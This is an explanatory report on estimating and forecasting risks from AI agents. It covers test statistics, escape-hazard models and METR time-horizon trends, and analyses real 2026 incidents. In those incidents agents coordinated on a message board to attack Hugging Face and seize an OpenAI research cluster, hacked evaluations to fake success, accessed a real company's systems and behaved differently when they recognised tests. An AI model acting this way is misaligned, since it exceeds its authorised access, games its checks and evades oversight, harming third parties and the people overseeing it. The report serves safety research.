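These results do not show that the score predicts real failures. Both the score and the outcome come from staged tests, and the researchers built each scenario around traits that the score measures. A model's general willingness to play a villain would raise both. In some scenarios, the researchers instructed the model to do the harmful act. For example, they told an agent that analyses malicious software to hide a copy of the attack code before deleting the sample. Following such an instruction is relevant to misuse but is weak evidence of the model's own motives.

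The study supports using cheap tests to decide which models need more expensive ones. Huang and colleagues also trained one Qwen model to correct the motives on which it had scored badly, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. This is some evidence that those motives contribute to the failures, at least in simulation. They acknowledge that they validated their results only in contained simulations and that more realistic ones are needed.

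A better check would compare a model's score before release with violations in company logs afterwards. Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the 2026 incidents. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real.

Replaying real transcripts brings tests closer to actual use. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found and attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. Anthropic restarted the transcript at chosen points and changed one piece of evidence at a time. The model kept accessing the company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a forceful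 note from the operator reduced it to zero.

This agrees with the finding in *The Missing Boundary* that clearly stated limits have a large effect, and it comes from a situation that nobody staged to provoke misconduct. But it covers only one model in one incident. Replays also must start from a failure, so they cannot uncover a kind of failure that has not yet happened.

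## Estimating rare failures from limited tests

Propensity evaluations usually run a scenario tens or hundreds of times, whereas a company may run its agents millions of times a year. A harmful action that occurs once in 100,000 runs would probably not appear in the test but would happen regularly in use. Testers therefore need ways to draw conclusions about failures they have not seen.

### What a clean record allows

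Suppose testers run an agent *n* times and see no failures. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 1,000 test runs with no observed failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may well be zero. After n such runs, the bound is about 3/n, or 4.6/n for 99% confidence. These bounds assume that the testers notice every failure. If their grader misses half of them, the 95% bound doubles to 6/n.

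The risk estimate for the agent that maintains a company's servers is based on the assumption that it tries to copy its files in one of every 100,000 runs where it can read them. Confirming that the rate is no higher would take about 300,000 such runs without an attempt, as many as the company has in 30 years at 10,000 a year. A thousand runs without an attempt would still be consistent with 30 attempts a year, 300 times the assumed figure.

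For a task with several steps, testers can start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and combine the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how high the agent's success rate could still be if it fails every test. For example, if the agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones, and the milestones are equally hard, its success rate at each could still be almost 9%, at 97.5% confidence.

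If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all four milestones in a row, which at that rate happens about once in 17,000 tries from the start. The testers can then be confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts. An agent that has opened an account or found a password usually keeps it, so the 10-attempt figure will often be the relevant one.

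Both figures hold only if the success rates measured in the tests are also upper limits on the agent's chance of success after any history of earlier attempts. A hidden common cause breaks this condition, as hidden capability did in the event tree. Suppose 1% of networks have a flaw that lets the agent past two milestones. Tests on fresh networks would show a 1% success rate for each milestone, and multiplying these rates would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

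### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only "failed" or "didn't fail" discards information about how close the model came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures at a much larger scale than they tested. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many responses, or calculate the model's probability of producing one particular harmful text.
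2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score it gives back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The maxima of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is nearly straight at the extreme end.

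In the invented example below, the testers have 1,000 prompts. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent of the worst prompt's probability halves, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² and so on.

| How rare the prompt is | Chance that it draws out the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
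| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

If the testers had sampled one response per prompt, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast shows that a million prompts would probably include one that causes a failure about a third of the time. Testers can also use the probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

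To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Some forecasts were far off, however, which made the average error a factor of about 50.

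They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were off by only 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But these were multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not reflect what an agent with real tools would do. Measuring each elicitation probability for such an agent could require hundreds of long runs. The checks also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, so forecasting from thousands of prompts to billions remains unproven.

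### When the worst inputs are missing from the test

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, and left changes in the inputs to later work. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined what happens when the test prompts are milder, using a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts came from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Developers can expect deployment prompts to differ from test prompts, since attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it.

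The forecast can also fail when the inputs have not changed. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and split them at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

One reason is that a fair random sample can miss the most dangerous kind of input. If this kind makes up one prompt in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. The fitted line then describes only the other prompts. A better forecasting formula would not help if the scores of ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of inputs can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by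 any amount in their worst cases, so showing that test prompts resemble real ones on average does not show that their worst cases are similar.

To fix this, they train the model until its worst cases follow the line. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password game. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model less cut it about threefold. Training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful, because the model may learn to fail in ways the score does not measure. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in its training.

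Testers can also estimate the chance that the next agent session will contain a kind of failure they have not seen before. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on this chance and checks them on 4,961 coding-agent sessions, for which the true value is known. Such a bound gives a probability to Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other", but does not measure how much damage an unseen failure would do.

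### Making failures more common on purpose

Testers can also use importance sampling, which makes failures more frequent and then corrects for the increase. They draw responses from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model produces a particular failure 1,000 times as often, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method to harmful answers, using models steered towards harmful behaviour.

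*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. It says the method's main weakness appears when the altered model rarely fails in the way the original does. The estimate will then usually be too low, but occasionally a single response with an enormous weight will make it far too high.

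An alternative is to approach the rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe responses, searches for similar prompts and repeats. If every round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The paper uses as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

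These methods also require testers to cause the failures they worry about. That is acceptable when the failure is an overlong answer, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately inducing severe failures may be dangerous even during evaluation. Testing an agent altered to attack other computers more often would require much stronger containment than an ordinary test.

### Risk that builds up over repeated attempts

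An agent may try several ways around an obstacle in a single run, so its risk depends on how long it keeps going. Bouke describes this with a competing-hazards model. A hazard here is the probability that something happens at a given attempt if the run has not already ended. It is a different use of the word from "a source of danger". Each attempt has four possible results:

- The agent completes the task within its limits, with hazard *s*.
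- It stops safely or asks a person for help, with hazard *g*.
- It escapes, with hazard *e*, meaning that an out-of-scope action takes effect.
- None of these happens, and the agent tries again.

The escape hazard is the product of two probabilities:

e = a × b

Here *a* is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. If the server agent tries a forbidden key 5% of the time and such keys work 20% of the time, *e* is 1%. Halving either number halves the risk. The two can be linked, because an agent may try more often when it can see a key.

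Splitting the hazard this way also helps interpret test results. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. Someone who saw only the 41% could not tell how often the model held back and how often the barriers around it blocked an attempt.

To escape at attempt *t*, the agent must first get through all the earlier attempts without completing, stopping or escaping. If *h* = s + g + e is the total chance that a run ends at a given attempt, the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is:

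F(K) = Σₜ₌₁ᴷ eₜ × (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ₋₁)

If the hazards stay constant, this simplifies to:

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Suppose an agent has a 0.01 chance of completing its task and a 0.01 chance of escaping at each attempt, and never stops safely. Over ten attempts, the probability of an escape is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) = 0.0915, which Bouke rounds to 9.2%. If both chances are 0.10, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 44.6%. Either agent would escape half the time if it could keep trying indefinitely, but the second agent's runs end sooner, so more of its escapes happen within ten attempts. If a company will accept a 5% chance of escape, it can allow the first agent at most five attempts and the second none.

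Safe stopping matters most when the task is impossible, because *s* is then zero. An agent with an escape hazard of 0.01 that never stops has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 attempts, and the chance keeps rising towards certainty. If it also has a 4% chance of stopping at each attempt, its chance of escaping never exceeds 20%. This fits the finding in *ImpossibleBench* that letting agents hand a faulty task to a human greatly reduced cheating.

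The formulas are standard statistics, but their use for agents is new and largely untested. Bouke's single-author preprint audits 102 evaluations, none of which records everything needed to estimate the model.

### From one agent to many

If *N* agents work independently and each has a probability *F* of escaping, the probability that at least one escapes is:

1 − (1 − F)ᴺ

For ten agents with the 9.15% risk from the first example, this is about 62%. For one agent given 100 attempts, the figure would be lower, at 43%, because that agent stops once it completes the task, whereas when one of the ten agents finishes, the other nine continue.

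Independence is a strong assumption even if the agents cannot communicate, because they may share a model, an impossible task or a misconfigured network. Without this assumption, the probability of at least one escape could be anywhere from 9.15%, if all ten agents escape together or not at all, to 91.5%, if no two ever escape together. The low end is still worrying for extreme risks, because any escape would involve all ten agents.

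A shared channel makes the agents' results depend on each other directly. If one agent finds a working key and posts it, *b* may jump from 20% to nearly 100% for every agent that reads the post. If agents report only successful escapes, the chance of a first escape stays at 62%, but the expected number of escapes could rise from about 0.9 to as many as 6. If they also share partial discoveries, such as which barriers they have already tried, a first escape becomes more likely too. In the attack on Hugging Face, some 1,200 agents were using an improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack, so treating them as 1,200 separate trials would make little sense.

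Communication could also reduce the risk, for example if one agent posts a legitimate solution or warns the others that the task is impossible. Bouke therefore proposes testing the hypothesis that *N* communicating agents behave like one agent with *N* times as many attempts. The experiment would give groups of agents the same total number of attempts, with and without a shared channel, and compare how often they escape.

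### When agents learn or recognise a test

The constant-hazard formula fails if an agent learns from blocked attempts. Suppose that the hazards of completion and escape are 0.01 each for the first five attempts, and that learning then raises both to 0.10. Testers who stop after five attempts would find a 4.8% chance of escape, and the formula would predict 9.2% for ten attempts, but the true figure is about 35%. The longer formula still works if testers measure the hazards at every attempt, but they can't do this for attempts beyond the end of their test. An agent that knows how many attempts remain may also behave differently near the end, so hazards measured under one limit may not apply under another.

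An agent can also carry learning from one run to the next if it keeps notes or its developer trains it on earlier results. A clean record from before that learning is then only weak evidence of how the agent will behave afterwards.

If an agent behaves well because it recognises a test, the clean run gives no evidence about how it behaves in real use. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure but recognises 900 of them as tests. Only the other 100 show what it does when it believes the situation is real, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3% rather than 0.3%. Running more of the same tests helps only to the extent that the agent fails to recognise them, and the testers may not know which ones it failed to recognise. An agent that conceals its out-of-scope actions also makes the estimate too low, because the records show fewer failures than occurred.

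OpenAI has tried to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have a new model respond in simulated conversations based on real ones, and count how often it misbehaves. They report that the model suspects it is being tested about as often in the simulations as in real use, and that the method can predict rates of misbehaviour after release. The sample is more representative, but no larger. As Eshra and colleagues point out, the simulation's estimates become less precise once the behaviour is rare enough, and a million simulated conversations without a failure would still leave an upper bound of three failures per million.

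## Forecasting when a dangerous capability will arrive

A developer that needs a year to secure its model weights has to know roughly what its agents will be able to do by then, and it cannot learn this by testing existing agents. To forecast when agents will manage one step of a scenario, an assessor chooses an indicator that rises with the ability the step requires, fits a trend to its past values, and estimates the level at which the step becomes feasible. The assessor then sets the alarm threshold below that level, because agents keep improving between tests.

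### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known indicator is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks its estimates, describes the procedure:

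1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
2. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent six times on every task in a larger set.
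3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them.
4. Analysts fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and read off where it crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If *t* is the human time, *H* the 50% horizon and *k* the steepness of the curve, it can be written as:

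P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about one hour, which makes *k* about 0.56. If this shallow curve held at every length, the agent would complete almost one in five month-long tasks, but would reach 99% success only on tasks of about eleven seconds. METR has too few very short or very long tasks to support such numbers. Still, the one-in-five figure is a reason not to assume that agents will always fail at a task until their 50% horizon reaches its length.

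In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. The objection is weaker where one success in many attempts is enough, but retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because a model may fail the same task every time. On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

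### Current values and disputed doubling times

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

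The first four rows come from METR (2026), which introduced version 1.1 of the task suite in January. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made recent horizons too long, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to the 12 in the table. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later value of 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5.

The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on where the trend line starts and which tasks are used. METR's January estimates are 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the older task suite, the estimate since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although the models had not changed.

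METR found that an exponential trend fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth that will later level off is harder to rule out, because it also looks exponential early on. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast period to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and argues that developers cannot keep raising the share of computing power they use for it at the same rate.

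The slowdown had not clearly arrived by the end of November 2026. That month METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, about 110 days per doubling, the horizon grows about tenfold a year.

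### When agents might complete a month of work

Suppose an assessor decides that an agent could keep a population of copies running once it can complete a month of skilled work, or 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year). *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the requirement at weeks, so a month is a reasonable choice but not a measured limit. If *L* is this level, *H* the current horizon and *D* the doubling time, the waiting time is:

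D × log₂(L / H)

Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6 at 80% success was 1 hour and 3 minutes, which is 7.3 doublings short of 167 hours. METR has found similar trends at both success rates, so the table uses the same doubling times for both.

| Doubling time | A month of work at 50% success | At 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
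| 131 days (since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The dates in the table span three years, and only the doubling time and the success rate are uncertain. All three doubling times predate the March correction, which lowered recent horizons, so the true doubling times since 2023 and 2024 are probably a little longer.

The November update allows a rough check of the 50% column. By the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the horizon should have grown to about 62 hours at 89 days per doubling, 36 hours at 131 days and 25 hours at 196 days. The reported horizon was a working week, or about 40 hours, which is closest to the 131-day projection. This is a single measurement, reported second-hand and made on a changed set of tasks, so it is not conclusive, but it is evidence against the slowest trend. If the horizon was 40 hours in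 September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of work in about April 2027.

The choice of starting model can change a forecast date as much as the growth rate does. The 80% column starts from Opus 4.6, but Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested only weeks later, an 80% horizon of 4 hours, almost two doublings above Opus 4.6's. At 89 days per doubling, starting from Mythos Preview would bring the date for 80% success forward from November 2027 to summer 2027.

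### A buffer for the time between tests

An alarm set at 167 hours would go off too late if the developer tests only occasionally. Suppose it tests every six months and needs three more months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, an agent scores just below the alarm threshold on one test and improves for nine months before the safeguards are ready. If its horizon doubles every 110 days, it grows 5.6 times in that period, so the alarm has to be set at 167 / 5.6, or about 30 hours. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, the alarm has to be set at 20 hours, and if it doubles every 196 days, at 63 hours. On the two faster trends, an agent that can complete a 40-hour week of work has already set off the alarm, although it may still be unable to complete the scenario's step.

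Testing more often takes fewer resources than building safeguards years early. If a developer tests every month and still needs three months to put safeguards in place, it could set the alarm at a time horizon of about 78 hours, assuming the horizon doubles every 110 days. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a measurement, so monthly tests are feasible for a developer with enough staff.

The buffer also has to cover unreleased models. METR's tracker contains only released models, and METR does not promise to measure all of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October 2026. If a developer's internal agents are four months ahead of its public ones, a rogue deployment inside the company becomes feasible about four months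 earlier than a forecast from public data would predict.

The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, is also a reason the trend itself might change. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that found increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Extending the trend in a straight line will give dates that are too late if AI speeds up its own development, because doubling times will keep shrinking, but dates that are too early if spending is responsible and its growth slows.

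### When the tasks run out

METR can bracket a model's ability only if its task suite includes tasks that the model fails. Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

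This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein says, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With a doubling every 89 days, AI agents would be able to do a month of work in May 2027 if the true value for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, but should have been able to by June 2026 if it was 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artefact. The later update makes this less likely, because its longer tasks also give a doubling time of under four months.

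Cheating makes the problem worse, because long tasks give agents more opportunities to exploit a flaw in the scoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents that appeared to succeed at long tasks but had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June estimate was about 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The first figure is nearly four doublings short of a month of work, and the second exceeds it.

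Counting cheating as success is wrong for this purpose, because a faked result would not keep a server running. But counting it as failure can make the estimated horizon too short, because the agent might have completed the task honestly without the loophole. It is best to fix the task and run it again. If that is impossible, the run provides no evidence about whether the agent can do the task, and the range for the horizon should stay wide. Cheating is also worth reporting separately, as evidence about the agent's propensity to cheat.

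METR has tried an indicator with no maximum score, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. Below this budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The test task is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six agents, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, of about 1% and 1.5%.

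Money is a convenient unit for a risk model because an assessor can compare the amount a task costs with what a criminal group or a replicating agent could afford. But the estimated cost of the human work is based largely on interviews with two contributors and a model's guesses. The agents also started from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, so an agent could do badly at improving it further and still be good at tasks that nobody has optimised.

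### Trends outside ordinary software

The indicator should measure the kind of work involved in that step of the scenario. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth in these domains but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecast of when agents will be able to break into networks should therefore start from cyber tasks, even if there are fewer of them.

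At the end of 2025, the UK's AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. It has since shortened that doubling time, and in May 2026 it reported that the newest models were again ahead of its trend. A company that plans for a doubling every eight months will prepare for attackers whose agents can handle tasks 2.8 times as long in a year, but if the doubling time is four months, those tasks will be eight times as long.

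Two revisions in the same direction suggest a developer should plan for a faster pace than the latest fitted trend. They are weaker evidence of continuing acceleration, because a single release can shift a trend fitted to a few leading models.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In 2024 Google DeepMind asked professional forecasters when models would get high scores on its tests of persuasion, cyber-offence, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) gives their median dates, which fall between 2025 and 2029 depending on the capability. Palisade's replication results of May 2026 would be early in that range, although the comparison is loose because Palisade used different and fairly easy tasks.

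More recent forecasts with a clear outcome have mostly been too slow. Cotra's January forecasts for 2026 are one example. Another is a forecast of models' time horizon without written reasoning, meaning how long a task they can do without writing out their reasoning. This matters for safety because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can't catch a plan the agent never writes down. Forecasters who used data up to April 2026 expected this time horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the bottom of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast.

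Expectations about AI's effect on research were also too low. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, compared with METR's estimate of about 1.9 times. Zvi adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Some forecasts have missed in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, had agents completing software tasks that take months by late 2026, while the November update has them completing tasks of about a week. Yet Zvi considers the speed-up of research to be several months ahead of the scenario. A forecast can evidently be too fast on one indicator and too slow on another, so it is risky to infer progress on one from progress on the other.

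This record is not a fair sample. People write about the forecasts that surprised them, and a forecast that is too slow can be proved wrong before its date, while one that is too fast cannot. The record still justifies wide ranges, and an assessor who has to choose a single trend for a safety decision should lean towards the faster one, because a late warning is worse than an early one.

### From a task length to a catastrophe

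The weakest part of a forecast is the claim that a certain score makes a step of the scenario feasible. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of the tasks' limitations: agents never have to deal with other agents, and few tasks limit the agents' resources or penalize mistakes. He also argues that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

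If every human time is twice as long as it should be, correcting the error halves all horizons and delays the forecast date by one doubling, or about four months, but the growth rate stays the same. The missing difficulties are a more serious problem than this bias, because they are most of what a replicating agent would face. METR assessed four AI companies and found agents strongest where progress is easy to verify, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary.

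Agents also do worse at ordinary work than at benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to Newsroom America, the newest models are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

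Naam tries to measure the gap. From company data, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If each doubling takes 110 days and agents improve as fast at real work as on the benchmark, the gap would delay a forecast by about a year and a half.

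Naam argues that it does not, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than predicted between June and October. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks seem to show faster progress. In October its agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at March's success rate more than doubled in seven months. Reliability on short tasks may be improving slowly while agents get further with long ones. Which trend matters depends on whether the scenario requires an agent to succeed reliably or only occasionally.

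Neither series measures the steps of a catastrophe directly. Hacking is like a benchmark task in that the agent can see at once whether it succeeded, so benchmark trends are probably a fair guide to that step. They are poor at predicting whether copies of an agent would stay hidden or survive a determined effort to remove them. Forecasting each step separately is therefore safer than giving one date for "autonomous replication".

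In the invented event tree for the server agent, a longer horizon would mainly help an escaped copy obtain the means to run more copies, a step with a 30% chance. If that chance rose to 100% and nothing else changed, the probability of catastrophe for each escaped copy would rise from about 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 2,000. An agent able to complete a month of work would probably do better at the other steps too, so the real increase could be much larger. Its size depends on how well the agent copes with people trying to stop it, which METR's time horizon does not measure.

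## Checking the models against real incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each reported that agents had reached real systems outside the tests they were undergoing. Assessors can compare their scenarios and estimates with what these agents did. None of the cases came close to a catastrophe, so they are evidence only about the early steps of a catastrophic scenario.

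### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden text. The agents ran on separate virtual machines without internet access but could fetch software from an internal package server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training had been leaving each other notes on this server since 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. In early July, heavy use by agents crashed the server. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes. They restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

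OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates from these figures that an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Many of the unsolved exercises were probably impossible, though some may have been solvable.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the agents' motives from about 1,300 transcripts. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They had also read the paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of the following days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's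 version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flag, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

The attack grew quickly on 11 July, after one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. By the next morning many of the runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Other agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. On 19 July staff began stopping the runs in response to a security alert. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

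Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support the employee's view better than the first claim. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined because it would help the group. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because nobody had authorised it to touch a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part.

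The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that its summaries may have been too charitable. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so this sample cannot show how many agents with an impossible exercise never looked for a way out.

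### The Anthropic and AISI cases

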